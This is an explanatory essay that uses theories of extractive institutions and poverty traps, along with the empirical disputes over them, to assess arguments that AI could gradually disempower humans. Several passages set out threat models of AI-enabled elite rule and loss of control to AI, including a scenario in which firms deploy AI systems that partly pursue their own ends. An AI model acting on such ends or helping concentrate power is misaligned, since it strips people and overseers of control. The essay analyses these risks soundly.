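# Extractive Institutions and Development Traps as Models for AI-Driven Disempowerment

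## Why theories of failing states are applied to AI

Political economists have long asked why some countries stay poor and badly governed for generations even when neighboring countries are visibly better run. Many answer that the people who gain from bad rules also have the power to keep them. Since 2025, several writers on artificial intelligence have used these theories to describe a possible future for countries that are now rich and democratic. They argue that if AI systems come to do most of the work that people do today, most people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state, without a coup or a machine revolt, and then have no means of getting it back. They call this *gradual disempowerment*.

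Theories of failing states are applied to AI because both subjects concern how much rulers depend on the people they govern. A ruler who needs people's work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and those people have leverage because they can refuse to cooperate. Political economists know a fair amount about what happens where that dependence is weak, but it is less clear whether their findings apply to AI.

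### Terms from political economy

*Institutions* are the formal and informal rules that govern economic and political life, together with their enforcement. The economist Douglass North called them the rules of the game in a society, and *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) starts from that phrase. In the late 1970s, Chinese peasants abandoned collective agriculture on their own initiative, an informal change in the rules that the government later made official.

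That example comes from *Rents and Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019), which briefly restates the theory in their book *Why Nations Fail*. The theory's central distinction is between inclusive and extractive institutions. *Inclusive institutions* give incentives and opportunities to a broad part of society. Under the early American patent system, for example, anyone who paid the standard fee could obtain a patent and have the state enforce it. *Extractive institutions* let a small group take income from the rest of society and keep others out of power. South Africa's Colour Bar, which had spread from the mines to the whole economy by the 1920s, banned black people from all skilled work. It produced large gains for white people and left black people with little reason to train for anything.

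An *elite* is the small group that holds most of the power and gains most from the existing rules. In Mexico in 1990, the elite included insiders of the PRI, the party that had governed since 1929, and businessmen who did well under it. One of these businessmen was Carlos Slim, who acquired the telephone monopoly Telmex intact when the state privatised it.

Power comes in two forms. *De jure power* is power that the formal rules assign, as when a constitution moves authority from a monarch to a parliament. *De facto power* comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise, regardless of the formal rules. Medieval peasants, for example, had no constitutional standing but sometimes managed to act together and revolt.

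Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a group's de facto power depends on its resources and on its ability to get members to act together when each would rather leave the risk to others. They base their theory on resources because, as they acknowledge, they have no satisfactory account of when groups manage to act together. This gap is a problem for applying the theory to AI, because most people own little and, apart from the vote, their leverage over governments and employers comes largely from their ability to act together by striking, deserting or rioting.

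In this framework, a change in technology or trade can shift de facto power, and a large enough shift can overturn the formal rules. Atlantic trade helped enrich English merchants and landowners until they could challenge the crown in the seventeenth century. Writers on gradual disempowerment expect AI to shift power the other way, from the many to the few, or away from humans entirely.

### The argument in steps

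The best-known version of this argument comes from Kulveit and colleagues, in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They released it in January 2025 and later presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as a position paper, which defends a view rather than reporting an experiment.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well, for two reasons. First, people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A culture must leave its members able to work and raise children, or it dies out with them.

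AI then replaces people because it offers a more competitive alternative in almost every role, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or any group of systems conspiring, because firms replace staff with software to cut costs and ministries do it to shorten queues.

Once people are no longer needed, the explicit controls weaken too, even if nobody abolishes elections. A household without wages has less to spend, so its choices as a consumer have less influence. Employers also lose nothing when people whose work nobody needs go on strike. Legislators may come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them, and even for knowing what the law is. An election would then replace the officeholders but change little of what the office does.

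Finally, losses in one domain spread to the others. Money shapes politics and culture, culture shapes what people vote for and buy, and the state decides who may own what. People who lose influence in one domain are therefore less able to defend themselves in the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count that outcome as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

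Only part of the argument rests on political economy. That part draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that European rulers who needed money and men for their wars had to bargain with the subjects who could supply them. It also draws on research on rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people's work, and so are a modern case of governments that need their citizens less. Both are grounds for thinking that a government's dependence on its people matters. But the argument includes no estimate of how much of a modern government's attention to its people comes from needing them, and how much from elections, courts and habit.

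The claim that losses spread from one domain to another is also only asserted, though it is plausible. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in the scenario makes the decline worse and none slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Threatened groups have seldom been so passive. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, raises a related doubt about culture, arguing that even if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, humans decide what sells as long as they have the money. That seems right but incomplete, because whoever produces culture also helps shape people's tastes.

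### How far replacement has come

Widespread replacement of human labour is still a forecast. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compare this forecast with American payroll records. Their August 2026 revision, with data through June 2026, shows no economy-wide displacement, but it finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of less exposed peers, mostly because firms hire fewer of them. The paper describes this as an early indicator, not a causal estimate. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, likewise finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take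 longer to find work, not because more of them lose it. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) expects painful disruption over years and probably decades, but no persistent mass unemployment. Payroll records show only what employers had done by a certain month, so they don't measure what AI systems could already do.

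### Elite rule with AI, and loss of control to AI

Writers on AI-driven disempowerment often shift between two accounts of who would end up with power. In one, a human elite rules by means of AI and no longer needs anyone else. In the other, all humans, including the elite, lose control to AI systems.

*Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes to elite rule with AI. A group could seize an institution with the help of an AI workforce, grow rich enough to bypass institutions, or erode other people's ability to understand what is going on, and these routes could reinforce one another. In the survey's illustrative scenario, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue by 2032, and a council of officials and company executives directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but don't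 need to, because their AI systems already draft the proposals and evaluate the options. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has a similar view, summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, that law, elections and the threat of strikes may formally survive but stop having much effect. 80,000 Hours also lists reasons why none of this may happen. For example, competition could give many people equally capable AI, and most people who are powerful today would lose from a rival's power grab, so they have reason to resist one.

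Loss of control to AI is a stronger claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans: they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic means of restoring it, now or ever. They could still be numerous and prosperous. Delegation alone does not qualify, because people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and the rules. Concentration of power does not qualify either, because a world run by a dozen people is still under human influence.

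Davidson thinks that the argument by Kulveit and colleagues mostly leads to elite rule. If wages vanish, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if states stop caring about citizens whose labour they do not need, their leaders stay in office. Leadership in AI may come down to a few countries and companies, with perhaps some dozens of people in charge. Davidson doubts that they would compete so fiercely that they all lose control, since they could ask truthful AI advisers where the competition was leading. Davidson estimates that if engineers solve *alignment*, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what their operators intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson presents this number as a guess made after a couple of days with the paper.

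The argument has a soft spot, which is the step from holding an office to controlling what it does. British governments act in the king's name, and the king decides almost none of it. An AI system built to serve a ministry might serve the ministry's routines and targets faithfully while the minister signs whatever arrives. Capital income has the same weakness, because ownership is worth only as much as the state's willingness to enforce it. (The kings did not drift into their position, though. Parliament fought one and beheaded him, and drove out another.)

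Davidson also tries to build the most convincing case for the other side, and finds it stronger than expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Firms gain an edge by deploying systems that pursue their own ends some of the time, and people adopt ideologies that excuse this. Those who hold back fall behind, so humanity's share of resources shrinks even though no system ever tries to seize power. The scenario requires AI to be somewhat misaligned and to remain so for years, while very capable systems are supposedly working to fix it.

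Theories of political economy describe some people extracting from others, so they bear fairly directly on elite rule with AI. To support a loss of control to AI, they would also have to explain how the elite loses power. The better the evidence that elites keep power through wars, reforms and constitutional changes, the more surprising it would be for them to let their own machines take it.

### When a historical analogy carries over

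A mechanism that worked in the past will work again only if the conditions that produced it still hold. White South Africans, for example, designed the Colour Bar to keep black labour cheap for mining and farming and to protect white workers from competition. Both aims make sense only if black labour is worth having. An elite with AI workers would have no use for such a rule. It would also have no economic reason to keep the excluded population fit for work, and that population could no longer shut down the mines by refusing to work. So the best-known kind of extraction might disappear and leave people worse off, or better off if the elite is generous. The South African case cannot show which would happen, because labour there was always worth having.

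*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the rentier state model directly to AI, on the grounds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Jedlička is more careful and uses historical analogies mainly as heuristics to highlight recurring patterns, without implying that AI will repeat any one precedent.

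Evaluating an analogy of this kind therefore means asking what conditions the mechanism depends on, how good the evidence is that it works as its theorists describe in the places where they claim to have found it, and which of its conditions AI would preserve, strengthen or remove. A mechanism with excellent historical support may not carry over to an economy run on AI, because it may depend on rulers who need workers or who eventually die. Such an economy may also meet all the conditions for a mechanism that has little evidence behind it.

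## When a feedback loop becomes a trap

The argument about gradual disempowerment relies on losses of influence that cause further losses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, conclude that people might never get their influence back. That doesn't follow from the feedback alone, because many feedback loops die out. Economists who study poverty have a fairly exact account of when such a loop leaves people stuck. They developed it for peasants and poor countries, but very little in it is specific to money. Azariadis and Stachurski, in *Poverty Traps*, even count failing institutions among the mechanisms that can keep a country poor on their own.

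### This year's wealth and next year's

The *transition curve* plots a household's wealth next year, on the vertical axis, against its wealth this year, on the horizontal axis. The household earns income from what it owns, consumes part and keeps the rest, so each level of wealth this year leads to some level next year. A 45-degree line from the origin marks the points where wealth is the same in both years. The household gets richer where the curve is above this line and poorer where it is below. Wealth stays the same where the two meet, and that level is called a *steady state*.

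The steady state is stable if the curve crosses the line from above to below, reading left to right. A household just left of the crossing then gains and one just right of it loses, so both drift back. If the curve crosses from below to above, the steady state is unstable, because any small push grows. Hardly any households stay at such a point for long, but it is the *threshold* between those that are sinking and those that are rising.

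A later survey by Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, also titled *Poverty Traps*, starts from a loop in which earnings pay for investment, investment builds productive capacity such as livestock, schooling or health, and that capacity produces earnings. The loop alone may well give a single steady state. In Robert Solow's model of economic growth, for instance, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so the curve flattens as it rises and crosses the 45-degree line at only one positive level of wealth.

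That one steady state may be miserable, and some economists therefore call it a poverty trap. Bandiera and colleagues use *trap* more strictly, to mean a bad stable steady state that exists alongside a better one. Two households with the same abilities can then end up far apart only because one started with more.

A trap therefore requires a stretch where the curve is steeper than the 45-degree line, so that an extra dollar today becomes more than one extra dollar next year. The curve may bend into an S, for example if people close to starvation save nothing and begin to save only as their income rises. Or it may jump where a household can first afford something that can't be bought in parts.

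### A gift of 4 and a gift of 6

Take a household that keeps 80% of its wealth from one year to the next and adds 2 from casual labour. Once it has 15 it can afford a workshop, which raises the yearly addition to 5. If *w* is this year's wealth, next year's wealth is

- 0.8*w* + 2 if *w* is below 15
- 0.8*w* + 5 if *w* is 15 or more.

A household with 10 keeps 8 and adds 2, so it stays at 10. A household with 25 keeps 20 and adds 5, so it stays at 25. Both steady states are stable. The threshold is at 15, where the curve jumps from 14, just under the 45-degree line, to 17, just over it.

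Two households that have settled at 10 each receive a gift, one of 4 and the other of 6. The last column shows a third household, which also receives 6 but lives where there are no workshops to buy.

| Years after the gift | Gift of 4 | Gift of 6 | Gift of 6, no workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 13.1 |
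| 4 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 10.6 |

The gift of 4 loses a fifth of its remaining value every year. The gift of 6 takes the second household over the threshold, and ten years later that household is 14 richer than it was before the gift.

For the third household, next year's wealth is 0.8*w* + 2 at every level of wealth. There is still feedback, since one more unit of wealth this year means 0.8 more next year and 0.64 more the year after. But each extra unit adds less than one unit the following year, so the effect of any gift fades, however large. A gift of 50 would raise the household's wealth from 10 to 60, but twenty years later it would be back down to 10.6.

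A jump does not guarantee a trap either. If the workshop cost 9, a household that started with 5 would reach 9 unaided in eight years and then continue to 25. If it cost 30, even the owners would slip back, because 0.8 × 30 + 5 is only 29. Two steady states exist only if the cost lies between 10 and 25. *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie, 2014) makes the same point about countries. In its model, a country saves a larger share of its income once its capital passes a certain level. If a poor country's growth stops short of that level, the country is stuck. If the level is slightly lower, the country reaches it unaided and there is no trap, even though the share it saves still rises with its capital.

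The shape of the curve also determines what kind of help works. A single payment of 6 is enough to get a household out of the trap, but a single payment of 4 has no lasting effect. Where there are no workshops, a household needs a payment of 3 every year, permanently, to stay at 25. Bandiera and colleagues therefore recommend large one-off transfers for people in a trap and regular support for people whose only steady state is a low one. Kraay and McKenzie note that if a country's only steady state is a low one, additional capital has no long-run effect unless something more basic changes, such as its productivity. Tests of how many poor households actually face a threshold have given mixed results.

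A household that is doing well can also fall into the trap. If it starts at 25 and loses 9 in a flood, it will recover. If it loses 11, it drops below the threshold and keeps declining until it reaches 10.

### Why the household doesn't start small

The workshop creates a trap only because the household can neither buy part of one nor borrow. If it could buy a tenth of a workshop for a tenth of the price and receive a tenth of the additional income, next year's wealth would be *w* + 2 for everyone below 15. The household would then go from 10 to 12, 14 and 16 without a gift. It could also escape by borrowing. At 10% interest, it could borrow the missing 5, repay the loan a year later and borrow whatever it still lacked. After four years it would own the workshop outright.

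Galor and Zeira's *Income distribution and macroeconomics* combines these two obstacles, with education in place of the workshop. Schooling can't be bought in small amounts and credit markets work badly, so wealth at birth determines who can afford to train, and the initial distribution of wealth affects a country's output even in the long run. Banerjee and Newman's *Occupational Choice and the Process of Development* (1993) applies similar reasoning to jobs. Poor people can't raise the money to start a business, so they work for wages for rich people, who supervise them. The number of poor people also affects what kinds of work exist, since employment contracts appear only where wealth is unequal enough. In one of the paper's examples, the initial distribution determines whether the economy prospers or stagnates.

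Hunger could produce a trap without any large purchase. In Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray's 1986 account, people who eat too little cannot work well enough to earn the food they need. Bandiera and colleagues write that a trap requires the elasticity of nutrition with respect to income, multiplied by the elasticity of income with respect to nutrition, to be greater than one. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If 10% more income buys 5% better nutrition, and that raises earnings by 4%, the product is 0.4. A 10% gain in income then leads to a further gain of 4%, then 1.6%, and soon almost nothing. For a trap, the 5% improvement in nutrition would have to raise earnings by more than 10%, at least over some range of incomes.

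### Factories that need one another's customers

A household could be in most of these traps regardless of what its neighbours did. Bandiera and colleagues call such traps *individual*, even when the "individual" is a whole country modelled as one decision-maker. In *societal traps*, an action is worthwhile only if enough other people also take it, so a society can be stuck even if none of its members would be stuck alone.

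*Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (Rosenstein-Rodan, 1943) gives the classic case. It was a wartime plan for a region where about a quarter of the population had too little work or none. Suppose 20,000 of these people leave the land to work in a large shoe factory. They earn more than before but spend only a little of it on shoes, so the factory cannot rely on them to buy its output. If a million people instead start work at the same time in many industries that together make most of what workers buy, they become one another's customers. An investor who looks at one factory at a time would never start building. Rosenstein-Rodan therefore wanted to plan the region's new industries as if they were a single huge firm. Economists later called this idea the *big push*.

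Nobody checked which assumptions the story needs until the 1980s. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) begins with a model in which a factory adds to other firms' sales only through the profits it pays its owners. If the first factory loses money, it reduces total income and makes the next one a worse investment, so building more only deepens the losses. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no firm wants to change what it is doing, even though each firm's sales depend on other firms' profits.

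The result changes if factories have to pay more than cottage industry because people dislike factory work. A factory then puts money in its workers' pockets even while it loses money itself. Let *L* be the labour available per industry. In a cottage, one unit of labour makes one unit of goods and earns a wage of 1. A factory uses up *F* units of labour before it makes anything, then produces *α* units of goods per unit of labour, and pays a wage of 1 + *v*. Nobody wants to build the first factory if

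*L*(1 − (1 + *v*)/*α*) < *F*(1 + *v*),

and all the factories together make a profit if

*α*(*L* − *F*) > *L*(1 + *v*).

Both conditions can hold at once. With *L* = 100, *α* = 2, *v* = 0.5 and *F* = 20, a lone factory sells 100 units of goods, pays 75 to the workers who make them and 30 to the workers who set it up, and loses 5. If every industry has a factory, each sells 160, pays 150 in wages and earns a profit of 10. The threshold is one half, the share of industries with factories at which the next factory breaks even. Without the wage premium, the first condition requires *F* to be above 50 and the second below 50, so they can't both hold and the trap disappears.

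Murphy and colleagues also obtain two equilibria in other ways. An investment that brings in income later raises later spending, even if it loses money overall, and a railway becomes affordable when many firms share its fixed cost. Except for the railway model, their models assume that firms sell mainly at home, since a country that can sell everything abroad doesn't need its own workers as customers.

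One-off help also works in a societal trap, but it has to reach enough firms at the same time. A subsidy for one shoe factory keeps only that factory open, and only until the money runs out. In principle, firms could escape without a subsidy if each became confident that the others would build. Bandiera and colleagues caution against relying on this, because where adjustment takes time, a society's starting point may matter as much as its expectations.

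### What would make AI disempowerment a trap

For AI, both axes of the graph would show human influence over economies, states and culture, which is much harder to measure than a household's wealth. Calling disempowerment a trap would require evidence that a society with very capable AI has two stable states, one in which people keep their influence and one in which they have lost it. It would also require evidence that a threshold separates the two, and that below it some force keeps reducing people's influence.

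Kulveit and colleagues argue that the force exists. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. People who expect machines to take over a task stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the machines more attractive than human workers. Losses in one domain spread to the others. Even remedies may feed the process: if a government supports citizens who no longer earn wages, they come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on their taxes.

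Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the bad state would be hard to leave, because a government with automated surveillance and security forces could stop unrest before it became a threat.

They leave the location of any threshold as a question for future research. More importantly, they do not establish that a good steady state would still exist. In their account, very capable AI removes institutions' dependence on people, and nobody yet has a convincing picture of how it could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence. The competitive pressure they describe already acts even on societies in which people hold nearly all the influence. Taken literally, their account describes a curve that lies below the 45-degree line all the way down to a single bad steady state, which means a steady decline rather than a trap.

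Suppose that workshops stop paying in the household example, and a household at 25 slides to 22, 19.6, 17.7 and 16.1. If workshops start paying again at that point, it recovers. If they start a year later, it has 14.9, can no longer afford a workshop, and sinks to 10 even though workshops pay again. The loss outlasts its cause only because there is a threshold. If human influence has no such threshold, people would regain it once the pressure from AI stopped. But that pressure comes from AI being cheaper and better than people at most work, which is unlikely to stop, so a steady decline could last just as long as a trap.

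The remedies would differ, however. If a good steady state exists, a temporary effort can be enough. For example, a single large distribution of shares in AI companies might leave people with enough influence to protect what they have. In a steady decline, the same measure would only delay the loss, and people would need a permanent counterweight or an agreement between states that removes the competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the more firms and states gain by evading them. That expectation fits a steady decline better than a trap.

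## What tests of poverty traps have found

Economists have looked for thresholds in national incomes, Ethiopian pastoralists' herds and Bangladeshi villagers' livestock. They have found fewer than many of them expected from the theory, and in 2026 critics strongly challenged the best-known finding of a threshold.

### Countries, herders and castes

If traps held many countries in poverty, incomes in poor countries should have stagnated. Kraay and McKenzie compared income per person in 110 countries in 1960 and 2010. In the poorest fifth, it grew by 2.2% a year on average, slightly faster than the 1.9% for all countries. A few countries did stagnate: income per person went from $347 to $396 in Burundi and from $2,491 to $2,289 in Nicaragua. But Nicaragua was seven times as rich as Burundi in 1960, so being too close to subsistence to save can hardly explain both cases. Kraay and McKenzie conclude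 that traps are rare. But they leave out traps that work through politics, which are the ones most similar to gradual disempowerment.

They also doubt that many households need to make a single large purchase, like the workshop in the earlier example. A tenth of 2,200 small firms in Sri Lankan towns had started with $100 or less, and start-up costs ranged widely above that. Someone who can begin by selling snacks from a tray and later buy a stall doesn't need to raise a large sum all at once.

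The closest real case that tests of poverty traps have found is among herders in remote parts of East Africa. *Stochastic wealth dynamics and risk management among a poor population* (Lybbert, Barrett and colleagues, 2004) used 17 years of herd histories from 55 households in southern Ethiopia, where cattle are almost the only thing a family can invest in. It found a threshold at 15 to 20 cattle. A family with that many can migrate to better pasture, but one with fewer stays near its base camp, where the worn-out land feeds only a small herd. The sample is tiny, but the researchers can identify the reason for the threshold, which most studies of traps cannot do.

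Raj Arunachalam and Ajay Shenoy (2017) found no threshold in a much larger study, which covered 7,500 rural households in India over 30 years. If all households hover around one steady state, those that look rich in one survey have mostly been lucky, so the richer a household looks, the more likely it is to lose ground by the next survey. A threshold would break this pattern, because a household just above it would be less likely to fall than one just below. Arunachalam and Shenoy found no such break in either the stagnant 1970s or the growth years from 1982 to 1999.

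They found instead that upper-caste households converged to a level of wealth three times as high as that of disadvantaged castes. This may feel like a trap to a family at the bottom, but a one-time gift of any size would raise its wealth only temporarily. A social order can evidently keep people poor for generations even without a threshold of wealth they must cross to escape.

### A cow worth $488 and a threshold of $504

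Surveys seldom catch households near a threshold, since households there soon become richer or poorer. In *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem by studying a large gift. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, offered very poor women a productive asset, training and temporary support, and 91% of them chose a cow as the asset. BRAC ran the programme in 40 areas. A randomly selected half received it in 2007, and the others had to wait until after 2011. The researchers followed about 6,000 households until 2018.

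Before the programme, the productive assets of households in these villages clustered around $15 and around $35,000, in dollars adjusted for local prices, with hardly any households in between. The gift moved more than 3,000 households into this gap, where a threshold would be if one existed.

Balboni and colleagues then plotted each household's assets in 2011 against its assets just after the gift. The curve was S-shaped and crossed the 45-degree line from below at $504. The median cow was worth $488. The $16 difference is roughly the price of a cart or a livestock shed, and a woman who already had a cart could take her milk to a better market. The gift left about two thirds of the households above this threshold. Over the next four years, they increased their assets by 16% on average, while those below lost 14%. By 2018, the gap in assets between the two groups had grown by about $540.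 In the villages still waiting for the gift, the same method gave a single steady state at a low level of assets.

By luck, the threshold was close to the value of the gift, so the gift left some households above it and others below. A gift worth half a cow or three cows would have left nearly all of them on the same side. But this closeness also makes the result fragile, because a small error in the value of a cow can put a household on the wrong side of the threshold. BRAC also randomized who got a cow but not how much the women owned beforehand, so the comparison between households above and below $504 is not an experiment.

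### The dispute of 2026

Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, applied the analysis to seven similar programmes in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh. None of the seven curves convincingly crosses the 45-degree line from below. In Ghana and India households lost assets on average wherever they started, and in Peru and Bangladesh they gained.

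They then went back to the original data. Their first objection concerns households that own nothing. Balboni and colleagues had used the logarithm of assets, so that a 10% change counts the same for a poor household as for a richer one. But zero has no logarithm, and 8.4% of households reported no assets after four years. The usual solution is to add a constant to every household's assets before taking logarithms, and Balboni and colleagues in effect added 1,000 taka, or $54.

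The choice of constant matters a lot. Suppose ten households own 10,000 taka each, then nine rise to 13,000 and the tenth loses everything. The middle column shows how these ten households did on average, and the last column shows what happens to the curve for the real households in Bangladesh.

| Constant added | Average change for the ten households | Curve for Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 taka | log rises by 0.06 | above the line throughout |
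| 1,000 taka | log falls by 0.02 | crosses the line at 9,309 taka ($504) |
| 1 taka | log falls by 0.68 | below the line throughout |
| None (no logarithms) | assets rise by 1,700 taka | above the line throughout |

No constant can turn a household's gain into a loss, but the smaller the constant, the more the one ruined household lowers the average. With a constant of 100 taka, the curve doesn't cross the line. Karlan and colleagues think that value is realistic, since even the poorest probably own a few farm tools that the survey missed.

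Their second objection is that whether a household counted as above the threshold depended partly on where it lived. Balboni and colleagues valued each gift at the median price of a cow in the area, and prices ranged from 7,500 to 12,000 taka. In 12 of the 20 areas that received cows in 2007, the cow alone was worth more than the supposed threshold, so every household there counted as above it. Of the 1,549 households that had reported owning nothing, 769 counted as above the threshold and 780 as below it, purely because of where they lived. The cheap cows were mostly in a poor northern region where rivers wash away the land. When Karlan and colleagues analysed areas with cheap and expensive cows separately, the steep part of the curve disappeared. Even among very poor households that had received no cow, assets grew faster where cows were expensive.

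In a May 2026 reply, *Why do people stay poor?*, the original team (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2026) now argues that an S-shaped curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trap once people or villages differ. A few very successful households can pull up an average in plain taka, while an average in logarithms comes closer to the typical household. The team also proposes another remedy for the zeros, which is to assume that every household owns at least the cheapest asset found among poor households in its subdistrict. The curve then crosses the line again, the opposite of the result under the earlier remedy, though both remedies are sensible.

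This reply concedes a lot, because the S-shaped curve was central to the 2022 paper. Balboni and colleagues now put more weight on the long-run comparison between areas with and without the programme. But the areas without it also received it after 2011, so the evidence for later years comes from comparing households above and below the threshold within the areas that got cows first, and cow prices distort that comparison.

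They also point out that Arunachalam and Shenoy's test rejects a single steady state both in areas with cheap cows and in areas with expensive ones. That result holds when Karlan and colleagues sort households into ten groups of equal size, but not when they use groups that span equal amounts of wealth. Nobody disputes that the programme made people better off on average, but the evidence for a threshold at $504 now looks weak. Karlan and colleagues still think that some households are surely in a trap.

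David McKenzie's more basic objection, in Development Impact's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*, is that households are poor at both steady states in the original curve, about $800 for the better one and $410 for the worse. He thinks that lack of schooling and living in the wrong place hold these women back far more than the lack of a cow. His earlier review with Kraay cites a visa lottery in which Tongans who moved to New Zealand saw their incomes rise by 263% within months, so if there is a large threshold, it may be the cost of migrating.

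### Half a gift in Egypt, and 27 experiments together

Assaad, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?*, addressed the weakness in the Bangladeshi study by randomizing the size of the gift among 3,469 poor households in southern Egypt. Some received assets worth about $700, some received half as much with a lighter version of the other support, and a control group received nothing. If a threshold lay between the two amounts, the households with the larger gift should have kept getting richer while the others slid back.

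That didn't happen. After 40 months the full gift had raised assets by 13,161 Egyptian pounds and the half gift by 8,156, compared with 6,654 in the control group. Monthly consumption rose by 240 pounds with the full gift and 276 with the half gift. Growth after the gift was, if anything, slightly faster with the half gift. Yet among households that received the same gift, those that started with more assets tended to do better, which could easily have been mistaken for a trap. This is good evidence against relying on that comparison to identify traps, in Bangladesh or elsewhere.

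The test can't detect a threshold below the half gift, though. A cow cost 27,500 pounds, more than twice the full gift, so for most households the test would also have missed a threshold at that price. A cheaper programme in Ethiopia had less success. IFPRI's *Can simpler cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (2026) found that savings and livestock income rose modestly but consumption did not improve for long. A small gift would produce this result whether it fell short of a threshold or there was no threshold.

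*Traps and Transfers*, by Jee, provides the broadest support for traps. It pools 27 randomized trials of cash and asset gifts covering 75,000 households. Jee estimated how much households produce with their assets and how much of that output they consume, then used these estimates to project how their assets would change. In 60% of the studies the average household has more than one steady state, but only about a quarter of households are in a trap. Although 59% own less than the threshold for their area, some of these are productive enough to save their way past it, and others would eventually fall back however much they received.

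Jee's *Escaping the Poverty Trap* puts the share in a trap at 10% to 26%, depending on the specification. The method assumes that a more able household produces proportionally more at every level of assets, which is plausible for farmers but less so in a city with many trades. Assaad and colleagues object that the method still relies on comparing households with different amounts of assets. Jee's threshold for Bangladesh, $547, is close to the disputed $504 but doesn't independently confirm it, because both figures come from the same households.

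### Why thresholds are hard to see

Most households are near a stable point, where the curve looks much the same with or without a trap. Only a shock can move them to the part of the curve where a trap would show, and large shocks are rare. In the Bangladeshi villages without the programme, only 5.9% of households had a gain comparable to the gift, and many of those gains seem to have disappeared within two years. More frequent shocks would not necessarily make a trap easier to detect, because they would also move households back and forth across the threshold until the groups above and below it were hard to tell apart.

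Differences between households can hide a trap completely. In the earlier example, a workshop adds 3 to next year's wealth and creates a trap if it costs between 10 and 25. Now suppose that costs differ from household to household and are spread evenly over that range. At a wealth of 15, a third of the households can afford a workshop and rise to 17, while two thirds can't and sink to 14. The average stays at 15. The same calculation works at every wealth *w* from 10 to 25:

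0.8*w* + 2 + 3 × (*w* − 10)/15 = *w*.

Every one of these households faces a trap, but the average curve runs exactly along the 45-degree line and shows no threshold at all.

It is just as easy to find a trap where none exists. Suppose two regions have no traps, but household wealth tends towards 10 in one and 25 in the other. Households observed at 14 are mostly in the poor region and falling towards 10, while those observed at 20 are mostly in the rich region and rising towards 25. If the two regions are analyzed together, there appears to be a threshold somewhere between 14 and 20. Karlan and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the cow prices.

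A researcher may also choose the wrong time span. A trap caused by hunger could show up within days, while one caused by lack of schooling may take generations to appear. And in a growing economy everyone's assets may rise, so there may be no threshold below which assets fall, even if the gap between rich and poor widens.

### One world and no control group

Karlan and colleagues warn that comparing households within an economy reveals little about a trap that keeps the whole economy poor. Economists can't run randomized experiments on whole economies, so they have used models, with conflicting results. Kraay and McKenzie describe a model of 127 countries in which about a quarter are in the worse of two possible equilibria. In another model, the trap tends to disappear when the assumptions change slightly, and where it remains, a one-time subsidy of about 5% of income is enough to end it.

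A trap in which people lose their influence to AI would be even harder to establish, because there is no second world without AI for comparison. Researchers could compare countries instead of villages if some let AI replace people and others did not, but countries use many of the same systems and compete in the same markets, so each country's choices affect the others. Balboni and colleagues distinguish households that will recover from bad luck, households with a permanently low steady state and households in a trap. A ten-year decline in human influence would fit all three descriptions.

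Past recoveries also reveal little about where a threshold lies. If a household at 25 has recovered from a loss of 9, any threshold is below 16, but there may not be one. Democracies have recovered from depressions and wars, which shows at most that those shocks were too small to push them below a threshold. They also recovered while their governments needed workers and soldiers. If AI removes that need, it changes the curve, and even a complete record of past recoveries won't show where the new threshold is.

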